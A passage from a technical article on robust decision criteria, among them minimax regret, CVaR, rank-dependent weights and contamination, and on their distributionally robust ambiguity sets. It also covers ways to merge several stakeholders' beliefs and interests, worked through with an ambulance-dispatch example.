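Halpern and Leung prove that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they meet ten axioms. Most are mild. For example, the person must be able to rank all the policies without cycles, must not rank one policy below another that it matches or beats in every environment, and must never object to hedging between two equally good policies. The independence axiom separates regret from worst-case performance. It requires the order of the policies on the menu to stay the same when the service mixes the same extra policy into each of them in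 the same proportion.

Maximin violates independence. It ranks C above A, by 60 to 40. Suppose the service must use another policy on half of all days, one that reaches 20 percent of calls on a normal day, 50 in a storm and 60 in a power failure. Mixing it with A gives 55, 50 and 50 percent, and mixing it with C gives 40, 55 and 60. Maximin now ranks A's mixture above C's, by 50 to 40, because the extra policy is strong where A is weak. Mixing halves every regret, so ranking by regret keeps the same order.

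Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on performance meets only a weaker form of independence, in which the extra policy must perform equally well in every environment, but its ranking never depends on the menu. Choosing between the two kinds of rule therefore means choosing between independence from the menu and the stronger consistency under mixing. A stakeholder who expects tactical proposals like policy D has reason to prefer independence from the menu.

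### Weights that depend on rank

A cautious stakeholder wants extra weight on a policy's worst results, whichever environments they occur in. Maximin puts all the weight on the single worst result, which is too cautious for most purposes. Kasperski and Zieliński (2015), in *Using the WOWA operator in robust discrete optimization problems*, point out that it can even accept a policy when another does equally well in the worst case and better in every other environment.

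Their alternative takes the probability of each scenario and, separately, a list of weights for positions from worst to best. The previous section used position weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with equally likely environments, and B won. Under these weights, the worst third of the total probability gets half the weight, so it counts 1.5 times as much as in an ordinary average. The middle third counts 0.9 times as much and the best third 0.6 times. With the first stakeholder's probabilities, the scores are 76.5 for A, 69.8 for B and 60 for C. A now wins because bad environments are less likely, although the attitude to risk is the same as before.

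Kasperski and Zieliński illustrate the idea with three routes through a network. The first has the lowest expected cost, 5.6, but costs 10 half the time. The second costs 5 with probability 0.7 and never more than 8, for an expected cost of 5.7. The third always costs 6. With position weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for the four scenarios, the first route scores 8.28, the second 6.32 and the third 6, so the route with the lowest expected cost ranks last.

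The User-Oriented Robustness metric of You and colleagues replaces the list of position weights with a curve. Let x run from 0 for the worst results to 1 for the best. The weight at position x is

$$W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k,$$

where k is the degree of caution. The score is the ordinary average at k = 0 and approaches the worst case as k grows.

To apply the curve, the service sorts a policy's environments from worst to best and gives each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability. The environment's new weight is the area under the curve over that stretch. For policy A with k = 1, the power failure covers 0 to 0.1 and gets 0.19, the storm covers 0.1 to 0.2 and gets 0.17, and the normal day gets the remaining 0.64. The score is 0.19 × 40 + 0.17 × 50 + 0.64 × 90 = 73.7. Using the area matters with a short list of environments because the curve is zero at the end of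 the normal day's stretch, so weighting by that value would ignore the normal day.

| Policy | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| B | 71.2 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Few stakeholders will have an opinion about k. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has a parameter that is easier to explain. CVaR averages only the worst outcomes, and the parameter α sets what share of outcomes to include. The worst 50 percent of policy A's outcomes consists of the power failure (probability 0.1), the storm (0.1) and part of the normal day (0.3 out of 0.8). The mean is (0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.5 = 72. For the worst 15 percent, only half of the storm's probability counts, and the normal day is excluded.

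| Policy | All outcomes | Worst 50% | Worst 30% | Worst 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 72 | 60 | 43.3 |
| B | 71.2 | 68.4 | 64.7 | 56.7 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With the environment weights fixed, the choice moves from A to B when α falls below about 0.39 and from B to C when it falls below 0.2. Two people can therefore agree on how likely each environment is and still want different policies.

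Both CVaR and the User-Oriented metric treat the weights as probabilities, so confusing importance with likelihood causes the largest errors here. In the earlier example, the first stakeholder thought that storms and power failures each happen on 2 percent of days and matter six times as much as normal days. Policy A's mean on the worst 15 percent of days is then 78, because most of those days are normal. Using the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 as probabilities would give 43.3 instead.

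### Mixing in the worst case

A stakeholder may trust a forecast, but not completely. The contamination criterion gives the forecast a share 1 − ε of the score and leaves the rest to the worst case:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_e p(e)\,J(\pi,e)+\varepsilon\,\min_e J(\pi,e)$$

For the first stakeholder, the scores are 81 − 41ε for A, 71.2 − 21.2ε for B and 60 for C. A wins while ε is below about 0.49, and C wins above about 0.53. B wins only in the narrow gap between them, although it wins over a wide range under CVaR. The contamination score depends only on a policy's average and its worst result. B's good performance in a storm, which this stakeholder considers unlikely, adds little to the average and nothing to the minimum.

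The two criteria also differ when a stakeholder gives an environment, such as a power failure, zero probability. CVaR then ignores that environment at every level of caution, while contamination still takes its worst case over every environment on the list. Contamination therefore gives some protection against a forecast that wrongly excludes an environment, but it is also more vulnerable to anyone who adds extreme environments to the list.

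### The ambiguity set for each criterion

Several of these criteria are equivalent to DRO problems. Once the ambiguity set is known, standard DRO algorithms apply, and the stakeholder can see which forecasts the criterion protects against.

With CVaR, the ambiguity set contains every distribution q that satisfies

$$q(e)\le \frac{p(e)}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

To calculate the mean, we collect probability from the worst environments until the total reaches α, then divide by α. Each environment contributes at most its whole probability p(e), so its weight after the division is at most p(e)/α. The weights also add up to 1, so the CVaR score is the expected performance under one distribution in the set.

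No other distribution in the set produces a lower score, because the one just described already puts as much probability as the limit allows on the worst environment, then on the second worst, and so on. Any other choice would move some probability from a worse environment to a better one. For the first stakeholder and the worst 50 percent, the limits are 1.6 for the normal day and 0.2 for each of the others. The worst permitted distribution for policy A is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and its expected performance is 72, as before. Averaging the worst half of outcomes therefore protects against a forecast that understates any probability by up to a factor of two. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so a robust problem that uses it can become a linear program.

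For contamination, the set contains every mixture

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\, r,$$

where r can be any distribution at all. The expected performance under q is (1 − ε) times the average under p plus ε times the average under r. The second average is lowest when r puts everything on the policy's worst environment, which gives the contamination formula. Another way to describe the set is that q(e) must be at least (1 − ε)p(e). If q meets this condition, then subtracting (1 − ε)p from it and dividing by ε leaves a valid distribution r. CVaR thus sets an upper limit on each probability, while contamination sets a lower one.

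A stakeholder can combine both limits by averaging the two kinds of score. If a share 1 − ε of the score comes from the ordinary average and ε from CVaR, the set contains the distributions with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p(e)\ \le\ q(e)\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p(e)+\varepsilon\,\frac{p(e)}{\alpha}.$$

At ε = 1 this is the CVaR set, and without the upper limit it is the contamination set.

Rank weights have a DRO form as long as they never increase from the worst position to the best. Any such curve is a stack of steps, where each step gives equal weight to some worst share of outcomes and none to the rest. A single step is a CVaR, so the whole score is an average of CVaR scores at different levels. The ambiguity set limits every group S of environments, as well as each environment alone:

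$$q(S)\le\int_0^{p(S)}W(x)\,dx$$

For the User-Oriented metric, the right-hand side is $1-(1-p(S))^{k+1}$. With k = 1, the first stakeholder's set allows a storm and a power failure to each have a probability of up to 0.19, but the two probabilities can sum to at most 0.36.

This condition on the weights also guarantees that a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. Under DRO, this holds because one distribution cannot be worse for both policies than each policy's own worst distribution. If two policies rank the environments in the same order, as A and B do, rank weights give the mixture exactly the average. Hedging then brings no benefit because both policies do worst in the same environments. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* places CVaR in a wider family with this property and reports a theorem by David Schmeidler that identifies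 the family with Choquet integrals, a form of averaging for ambiguous probabilities.

Some popular targets break the condition. Suppose a city compares A, B and C by the percentage of calls that crews can reach on at least 85 percent of days. A scores 50, B 70 and C 60, so B wins. B would still win if its crews reached nobody during a power failure, because the target puts all the weight on one position and none on anything worse. In finance this measure is called value at risk. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) lists it as lacking convexity, which is the hedging property expressed in terms of losses, so no ambiguity set can reproduce it. Nor can an ambiguity set reproduce the Hurwicz rule with any optimism, because that rule failed the coin-toss test in the previous section.

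Regret criteria are DRO problems too, but the quantity inside the formula is regret. The largest regret of a policy equals its highest expected regret over all distributions, since the worst distribution puts everything on one environment. The expected regret under q is

$$\sum_e q(e)\,J^*(e)-\sum_e q(e)\,J(\pi,e).$$

The first sum is the same for every policy only while the distribution is fixed. If the worst distribution differs between policies, the first sum can differ too. The search for the worst distribution then finds environments where a policy falls far short of what was possible, even if it performs well there. For B, that environment is the normal day, when it reaches 74 percent of calls.

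Adding policy D reverses the order of A and B under minimax regret. It cannot do so under DRO on performance, so no ambiguity set on performance can reproduce minimax regret for every menu of policies.

Weighted regret needs one more step, because a distribution multiplied by a credibility weight below 1 sums to less than 1. Halpern and Leung call the result a sub-probability measure. Assigning the missing probability to an imaginary extra environment in which every policy has zero regret leaves all the scores unchanged and turns their rule into ordinary DRO on regrets. The false twin can be understood the same way, except that every policy has zero performance in the imaginary environment, so a weight of 0.1 on the power failure amounts to a 90 percent chance that crews reach nobody.

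| Criterion | Quantity | Ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Performance | Only p |
| CVaR | Performance | Each probability at most p(e)/α |
| Contamination | Performance | Each probability at least (1 − ε)p(e) |
| Rank weights that never increase | Performance | An upper limit on every group of environments |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Every distribution |
| Weighted minimax regret | Regret times environment weight | Every distribution |
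| Minimax weighted expected regret | Regret, with an extra environment where it is zero | One distribution for each forecast |

### Setting the degree of caution

Each robust criterion on performance has a number that somebody must choose, such as k, α or ε. Analysts often size an ambiguity set by statistical convention, so that it contains the true distribution with 95 percent confidence. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, see no reason to expect such a confidence level to lead to good decisions. They suggest that the decision maker look directly at how much expected performance is given up for robustness. For each policy, they compare the expected result under the forecast with the policy's sensitivity, which is how fast the worst-case expectation deteriorates as the ambiguity set starts to grow.

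For contamination, the sensitivity is the gap between a policy's average and its worst result. Under the first stakeholder's weights, the gap is 41 points for A, 21.2 for B and zero for C. Moving from A to B lowers expected performance by 9.8 points and the sensitivity by 19.8. Moving from B to C lowers expected performance by another 11.2 points and the sensitivity by the remaining 21.2. A stakeholder can judge whether these trade-offs are worthwhile without knowing about ε.

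The service can also work backwards from a stakeholder's answer to the question about caution. Suppose the first stakeholder considers reaching 45 percent of calls every day just as good as reaching 90 percent on half the days and 30 percent on the other half. If this stakeholder also places 60 percent halfway in value between 30 and 90, the answer reflects caution about risk. If the halfway point were 45 percent, the shape of the value scale would explain the whole answer, and adding a robust criterion would count the same concern twice.

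The answer of 45 fits the User-Oriented metric with k = 1, CVaR with α = 2/3, and contamination with ε = 0.5. But these three criteria don't all select the same policy.

| Policy | User-Oriented metric, k = 1 | CVaR, α = 2/3 | Contamination, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.5 |
| B | 68.8 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

One answer therefore fixes the amount of caution only after somebody has chosen the formula. To help with that choice, the interviewer can ask a second question that keeps the levels at 90 and 30 percent but makes bad days rarer, at one day in ten. The equally good steady level should then be 78.6 percent under the User-Oriented metric, 81 under CVaR and 57 under contamination. A stakeholder who answers about 80 worries much less as bad days become rarer, and should use rank weights or CVaR. Contamination better describes a stakeholder who answers about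 57, because they remain worried even when bad days are rare.

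## Combining the stakeholders: pooled weights, merged ambiguity sets or summed scores

After each stakeholder has chosen a robust criterion, the ambulance service has three scores for every policy and needs one. It could average the stakeholders' environment weights and apply a robust criterion to the result, turn each person's criterion into an ambiguity set and merge the sets, or let each person score the policies and then combine the scores. We assume for now that the three stakeholders count equally and share one performance measure, the percentage of calls that crews reach in time.

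### Averaging before or after the robust criterion

With plain weighted averages, averaging the stakeholders' weights before scoring gives the same result as averaging their individual scores. The average of the three sets of weights is about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33), which gives scores of 61.3 for A, 64.8 for B and 60 for C, so B wins under either method.

A robust criterion can break this equality. Suppose every stakeholder uses CVaR for the worst 50 percent of outcomes.

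| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 72 | 68.4 | 60 |
| Second stakeholder | 48 | 66 | 60 |
| Third stakeholder | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of the three scores | 53.3 | 61.5 | 60 |
| CVaR under the averaged weights | 43.3 | 56.7 | 60 |

The service would choose B if it averaged the scores, but C if it averaged the weights first. This is because averaging the weights treats the stakeholders' disagreement as risk. The first two stakeholders give a power failure a probability of 0.1, so under A or B it makes up a fifth of their worst half. It makes up all of the third stakeholder's worst half. Across the three stakeholders, these shares average 47 percent. But under the averaged weights, a power failure has a probability of one third and makes up two thirds of the worst half.

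Averaging the stakeholders' weights into $\bar p$ and then computing CVaR never gives a higher score than averaging their separate CVaR scores. Stakeholder i's ambiguity set limits each probability to $p_i(e)/\alpha$, so averaging one distribution from each set gives a distribution within the limit $\bar p(e)/\alpha$. That limit can also allow distributions that do not arise this way, so the set around $\bar p$ is at least as large and its worst case at least as bad. The same inequality holds for all rank weights that never increase from the worst position to the best. With contamination, averaging the weights and averaging the scores give the same result if all stakeholders use the same ε.

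Whether to combine the stakeholders' views before or after applying caution depends on what the stakeholders are contributing. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, interpret the weight on an expert as the probability that the expert's forecast is correct. If the service thinks that one of its three advisers is right but has no idea which, the averaged weights are its own probabilities, and it should apply its caution to them. If the three are residents with different needs, none of them is "right" in this way, so it makes more sense to let each apply their own caution and then combine the scores.

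Scoring first also lets the stakeholders use different criteria. Suppose the first uses a plain average, the second uses CVaR for the worst half and the third uses maximin. Their average scores are 56.3 for A, 62.4 for B and 60 for C. Averaging the weights first would require all three to agree on one criterion.

When new evidence arrives, the result also depends on whether the decision maker averages the experts' probabilities before or after updating them. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts forecasting a disease outbreak. Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. If they update first, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, Bob remains certain that it is severe, and the average gives each a probability of 0.5. If the decision maker averages first,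 a mild outbreak has probability 0.05 and a severe one 0.5, so after updating, the odds are ten to one that the outbreak is severe. Yang argues that this difference is reasonable, because the outbreak is evidence that Alice was a poor predictor, and this is lost if the decision maker sees only her updated forecast. The argument applies only to weights that express probability, not importance.

### The ambiguity set behind a combined score

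Let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be stakeholder i's ambiguity set and $\lambda_i$ the stakeholder weight, with the stakeholder weights adding up to 1. Stakeholder i's cautious score for a policy is

$$V_i(\pi)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_i}\sum_e q(e)\,J(\pi,e).$$

A weighted sum of these scores is a DRO problem over the weighted average of the sets:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i V_i(\pi)=\min_{q\in\bar{\mathcal{P}}}\sum_e q(e)\,J(\pi,e),\qquad \bar{\mathcal{P}}=\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i q_i \,:\, q_i\in\mathcal{P}_i\Big\}.$$

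The averaged set contains every distribution we can get by picking one distribution from each stakeholder's set and averaging the picks with the stakeholder weights. Expected performance under such an average is the weighted average of the expected performances under the picks. We can minimize each of these separately, because the pick from one set doesn't restrict the pick from another. Each minimum is that stakeholder's own score, so the lowest expected performance over the averaged set is the weighted average of the stakeholders' scores, which proves the identity.

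The service could also judge a policy by its lowest stakeholder score. This is DRO over the convex hull of the union of the sets, which contains every distribution that at least one stakeholder takes seriously and every mixture of such distributions:

$$\min_i V_i(\pi)=\min_{q\in \mathrm{conv}(\cup_i\mathcal{P}_i)}\sum_e q(e)\,J(\pi,e).$$

The lowest score is the lowest expected performance under any distribution in the union. Adding mixtures of these distributions does not change this minimum, because expected performance under a mixture is an average of the values under its components and cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

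Crès and colleagues connect the two rules with a set Λ of possible stakeholder weights, which must be closed and convex (it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members). The service scores a policy by its lowest weighted sum over all the weights in Λ:

$$\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\sum_i\lambda_iV_i(\pi)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}_\Lambda}\sum_e q(e)\,J(\pi,e),\qquad \mathcal{P}_\Lambda=\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_iq_i \,:\, \lambda\in\Lambda,\ q_i\in\mathcal{P}_i\Big\}.$$

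For any fixed λ, this is the first identity, and taking the lowest value over Λ on both sides proves the rest. The rule is the weighted sum when Λ contains a single set of weights, and the lowest score when Λ contains all possible weights. Crès and colleagues also prove the converse. If a combined score has the form on the left for every conceivable policy, its ambiguity set must be $\mathcal{P}_\Lambda$, because only one closed convex set can produce a given cautious ranking.

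They introduce Λ because the convex hull ignores how many people hold a view. If nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4, just as it would if nine had said 0.1 and one 0.4. If each expert must receive at least 5 percent of the weight, the lone expert's weight can be anything from 5 to 55 percent, so the range is 0.235 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.265 in the second.

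The service needs only the stakeholders' scores to apply any of these rules. A stakeholder can therefore keep their ambiguity set private without changing how the service ranks the policies. When there are many candidate policies, though, it is easier to ask a stakeholder for the set or the formula than for a score for every policy.

In operations research, *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*, by Hu and Mehrotra, uses a similar idea to find the decision with the best weighted sum of objectives under the worst weights in a given region. If the objectives are the stakeholders' plain expected performances, this is the Λ rule with one distribution in each stakeholder's set. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, by Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), applied the method to hospital planning, with weights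 for waiting time, staff workload and cost that came from language models playing different stakeholders. The robust method gave a different appointment schedule from the average weights in 10 of 16 comparisons and a different emergency department configuration in 5 of 6.

These counts show that the choice of rule can matter in practice. But the weights are not very reliable, because the models' choices between pairs of emergency department configurations depended largely on which option was presented first.

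### Three ways to merge the same sets

A third way to merge the sets is to intersect them, which keeps only the distributions that every stakeholder considers plausible. The comparison is easy with contamination sets, in which each environment gets at least 1 − ε times its forecast probability. A larger ε means more doubt about the forecast.

Suppose first that all three stakeholders have ε = 0.2. Their scores for B are 66.96, 65.04 and 53.52. The average is 61.84, compared with 57.07 for A and 60 for C, so B ranks first under the averaged set. Under the hull, B's score is the lowest of these three, 53.52, so C ranks first with 60.

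The intersection is empty. A distribution in it would have to give each environment at least 0.8 times the highest probability that any of the three forecasts gives that environment. These highest probabilities are 0.8 for a normal day, 0.7 for a storm and 0.8 for a power failure. They add up to 2.3, so the minimum probabilities add up to 1.84, but a distribution's probabilities must add up to 1. No two of the three sets overlap either. For all three to overlap, 2.3 × (1 − ε) must be at most 1, so ε must be at least 0.565.

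At ε = 0.6, the minimum probabilities are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.32. They add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for each policy's worst environment. The worst-case performance of B is then

$$0.32\times74+0.28\times70+0.32\times50+0.08\times50=63.28.$$

| Merged set | Doubt | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60 | B |
| Hull | 0.2 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 60 | C |
| Intersection | 0.2 | – | – | – | None |
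| Average | 0.6 | 48.5 | 55.9 | 60 | C |
| Hull | 0.6 | 42.4 | 51.8 | 60 | C |
| Intersection | 0.6 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 60 | B |

With the average, the choice moves from B to C when ε passes about 0.32. With the hull, the choice is C at every ε, even zero, because the third stakeholder gives both A and B their lowest scores and so decides the outcome alone. A suitable Λ reduces that stakeholder's influence. At ε = 0.2, B is chosen as long as Λ guarantees every stakeholder at least about 26 percent of the weight.

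The merged sets also differ in shape. Destercke, Montes and Miranda (2021), in *Processing Multiple Distortion Models*, examine what happens when an analyst merges models built around a forecast, such as contamination sets. The average of our three sets is another contamination set, with the averaged weights as its forecast and the same ε. The intersection at ε = 0.6 is also a contamination set, but its forecast is (0.348, 0.304, 0.348) and its ε is only 0.08, so the forecast gets 92 percent of the score, even though each of the three people gave their own forecast only 40 percent.

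The sets first overlap at ε = 0.565, where their intersection contains a single distribution and so leaves no ambiguity. As the stakeholders become less certain, the method goes from giving no answer to treating one distribution as certain, and then gradually becomes more cautious. It chooses B until ε reaches about 0.70, then C.

At ε = 0.2, the hull's minimum probability for every environment is 0.08. A contamination set with those minimums would allow a storm to have a probability of up to 0.84, but no distribution in the hull gives a storm more than 0.76, so the hull isn't a contamination set. An analyst who described the hull by its minimums alone would protect against forecasts that no combination of stakeholders supports.

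### When the intersection overrules everyone

At ε = 0.6, the first, second and third stakeholders' cautious scores for B are 58.48, 57.52 and 51.76, and all three give C a score of 60. All three therefore prefer C, but the intersection selects B with a score of 63.28, which is higher than any of them gave it. In this example, all three stakeholders prefer C at every value of ε for which the intersection selects B.

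The stakeholders prefer C because each fears a distribution in which power failures are common, but at least one other stakeholder's requirement rules out each of these distributions. For B, the first stakeholder's worst distribution is (0.32, 0.04, 0.64), which gives a storm a lower probability than the 0.28 that the second requires. The second's worst distribution is (0.08, 0.28, 0.64), which gives a normal day less than the 0.32 that the first requires. The third's worst distribution, (0.04, 0.04, 0.92), violates both requirements. All three distributions give a power failure a probability of at least 0.64, but that probability can be at most 0.40 once the service applies all the requirements together.

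With only two environments, using the overlap cannot reverse a ranking that all stakeholders share. A distribution is then a single number, such as the probability of a storm, and each stakeholder's set is a range. The overlap takes its lower end from one stakeholder's range and its upper end from the same or another stakeholder's range, so a policy's worst case over the overlap is the highest of the stakeholders' own scores. If every stakeholder scores C above B, the highest score for C is also above the highest score for B. With three environments, the overlap can combine one stakeholder's minimum probability for a normal day with another's minimum for a storm, and it can exclude the worst distributions of all three stakeholders.

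Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, shows how general the problem is. He considers rules that turn any collection of ambiguity sets into one and requires a policy's combined score to depend only on the scores the individuals give that policy. With at least three environments, any such rule that respects unanimous preferences must be the Λ rule. The intersection doesn't meet the requirement on scores, because the three scores for B aren't enough to determine where the sets overlap.

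The case for the intersection is that it pools information. Suppose the first stakeholder has call logs showing that normal days have a probability of at least 0.32, the second has weather records showing at least 0.28 for storms, and the third has maintenance reports showing at least 0.32 for power failures. If all these records are sound, power failures cannot have a probability above 0.40. The service would then be overruling opinions about C that anyone who saw all three sets of records would give up.

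*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar case with an example from European climate policy. The French government puts the probability of four degrees of warming between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 percent. The intersection of these ranges is 40 to 50 percent, and their hull is 10 to 60 percent. If the French range were 10 to 30 percent, the ranges would not overlap, and the European Commission would face the same choice as the service in our example, which is to leave somebody out or use a rule such as the hull.

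Danan and colleagues count a preference as unambiguous only if it holds under every distribution in a person's set. The intersection never overrules a unanimous preference of this kind, and none of our stakeholders has one for C over B. The third stakeholder's set, for example, includes (0.64, 0.04, 0.32), under which B scores 66.2 and so beats C. The stakeholders share a cautious choice between two options, either of which could turn out better. After the merger, B is the best choice at any degree of caution, because its expected performance within the intersection is at least 63.28, while A's is at most 62.8 and C's is always 60.

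This defence works only if the sets contain information. *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) treats the intersection as a logical "and" and the hull as a logical "or". The intersection is appropriate if every report is correct, and the hull if at least one is. Both require the reports to describe the same context. The overlap between the second and third stakeholders' sets is meaningless if the second's storm figures cover only the winter and the third's maintenance reports cover the whole year.

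A contamination set may also reflect a stakeholder's preferences rather than their beliefs about the world. The second stakeholder may give storms a high weight because results in storms matter more to them, and shared evidence cannot turn that into a reason for the third to worry less about power failures. Similarly, a large ε may reflect a dislike of risk rather than a lack of data. Hill notes that a worst-case rule cannot distinguish belief from attitude to uncertainty.

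Even with genuine beliefs, the overlap can look more certain than the evidence allows. Crès and colleagues give the example of one expert who thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2 and another who thinks the reverse. The only distribution they share is fifty-fifty, so a decision maker who adopts it acts as though the odds were known, even though both experts admitted they were unsure. Crès and colleagues describe the result as "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts."

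The intersection also gives the most power to whoever expresses the least doubt. If the first stakeholder were certain of the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the other two used maximin and allowed every distribution, the intersection would contain only the first stakeholder's weights. The service would then adopt A, which the other two consider the worst policy. Averaging the three scores would lead to C instead.

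*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) proposes a condition that would rule out the result at ε = 0.6. Whichever distribution we pick from each person's set, the merged set must contain some weighted average of the picks. Suppose Ann thinks a reform will succeed with probability 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob thinks 0.2 to 0.3. The merged set can't then contain only 0.8, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.3 is that high. In the ambulance example, we can pick each stakeholder's worst distribution for B. Any weighted average of the three gives a power failure a probability of at least 0.64, but the intersection allows at most 0.40, so it fails the condition. The averaged set and the full hull both meet it.

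Kurata and Nakamura also think it natural for the merged set to include any distribution that everyone finds plausible. The hull always includes such a distribution, and so does the averaged set, since the average of three copies of a distribution is the distribution itself. The service would therefore need the intersection only to exclude distributions that at least one stakeholder finds implausible.

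To find out which case applies, the service can show the stakeholders each other's evidence and ask them for new sets. If the first stakeholder studies the weather records and agrees that storms have a probability of at least 0.28, the intersection matches that stakeholder's revised view on storms. If the stakeholders keep their sets, the service should average the scores. If it also wants some protection against having chosen the wrong stakeholder weights, it should instead use a Λ that guarantees everyone a minimum weight.

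### When the stakeholders measure performance differently

So far, everyone has used the same table. Now suppose the service covers a coastal district and an inland district with the same number of calls, and each district judges a policy by the calls within its own borders. Policies A and B treat the districts alike. Policy C moves crews to the coast in a storm and inland in a power failure.

| Policy and district | Normal day | Storm | Power failure | Worst |
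|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both districts | 90 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| B, both districts | 74 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| C, coast | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| C, inland | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The averages over the two districts are still the original figures, including 60 for C in every environment. If both districts use maximin and the service averages their scores, A gets 40, B gets 50 and C gets 40, so B wins.

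No ambiguity set over environments can produce these scores from the average performance. C reaches 60 percent of all calls in every environment, so its expected performance is 60 under every distribution, including the worst one. The score of 40 comes from two different environments, because the coast does worst in a power failure and the inland district does worst in a storm. The proof for averaged sets relied on a shared performance measure. Here each district has its own, and averaging the two worst distributions would lose the information about which environment is worst for which district.

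The solution is to treat each combination of a stakeholder and an environment as a separate case, such as "the coast in a power failure". Let $J_i(\pi,e)$ be the performance of policy π in environment e as stakeholder i measures it, and let m(i, e) be the weight on that pair. Then

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\min_{q_i\in\mathcal{P}_i}\sum_e q_i(e)\,J_i(\pi,e)=\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_{i,e}m(i,e)\,J_i(\pi,e),$$

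$$\mathcal{M}=\big\{m \,:\, m(i,e)=\lambda_i q_i(e),\ q_i\in\mathcal{P}_i\big\}.$$

The two sides are equal because choosing m means choosing one distribution for each stakeholder, and these choices are independent. The weights on a stakeholder's pairs add up to $\lambda_i$, so the worst case can move weight between environments but not between people. For policy C, the worst case puts a weight of 0.5 on each of "the coast in a power failure" and "inland in a storm", which gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40.

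This is ordinary DRO with more environments, because an algorithm can treat each pair of stakeholder and environment as a separate environment. For example, two districts and three environments make six pairs. If all the stakeholders share one performance measure, only the total weight on each environment matters, and the formula reduces to DRO over the averaged set. To use a worst case over stakeholder weights, the service lets λ vary within Λ in the definition of $\mathcal{M}$.

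Pairs also accommodate a stakeholder who wants to limit regret while the others look at performance. That stakeholder's measure is minus the regret in each environment. The stakeholder weights must then also set how many points of regret in one person's score are worth a point of performance in another's. The same difficulty arises if one person counts calls and another counts money.

### The sum of the worst cases or the worst case of the sum

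The service could also add up the districts' results first and then look for the worst environment:

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_e q(e)\sum_i\lambda_i J_i(\pi,e).$$

This rule needs a single ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ for everyone. In the district example with maximin, it gives 40 for A, 50 for B and 60 for C, so it selects C. The sum of the worst cases selects B. If all the stakeholders use the same set, the sum of the worst cases is never higher than the worst case of the sum, because each stakeholder's worst case may come from a different distribution, while the worst case of the sum uses one distribution for everyone.

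*Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (Lobo, Payan and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst case of the sum to assign reviewers to conference papers. The stakeholders are groups of papers, such as subject areas, and how well each reviewer suits each paper is uncertain. The method adds up the groups' results and maximises the total under the worst estimates in a shared set. *Robust Multicriteria Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming Models* (2015) also combines the criteria first, applying CVaR to their weighted sum and then taking the worst case over a set of weights.

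The worst case of the sum suits an organisation that is responsible for the total. Only one environment occurs at a time, so the coast and the inland district never suffer their worst results under C on the same day. C's score of 40 combines those two results, so it is too low for a service that aims to reach as many people as possible across the whole area. Choosing B because of that score lowers the guaranteed total from 60 to 50 percent.

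The sum of the worst cases is more suitable when each stakeholder needs a separate assurance. For example, a district may have to tell its residents what they can count on, or pay for enough volunteers to cover its own worst day. Extra crews on the coast during a storm don't help an inland resident whose ambulance doesn't arrive. Under C, each district can count on only 40 percent. The 40 is an average of the two districts' assurances, so it doesn't matter that their worst days never coincide.

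If the two worst days can coincide, with a storm hitting the inland district while the power is out on the coast, that combination belongs on the list of environments. If each district's result under C depends only on local conditions, C reaches 40 percent of calls overall in the new environment and the two rules agree, so their earlier disagreement came from the incomplete list.

If the stakeholders also disagree about probabilities, the service must merge their ambiguity sets before it can calculate the worst case of the sum, but it can add up their individual worst cases without merging the sets. In a second version of their problem, Lobo and colleagues judge a policy by its lowest stakeholder score. If the service does the same and each district considers only its worst environment, it doesn't matter whether the service takes the minimum over districts or environments first. Either way,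 C scores 40 percent. The order can matter when the districts are less cautious. For example, under a single forecast that gives a storm and a power failure a probability of one half each, both districts expect 60 percent from C, although one of them is certain to get 40.

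## When stakeholders differ in both beliefs and interests

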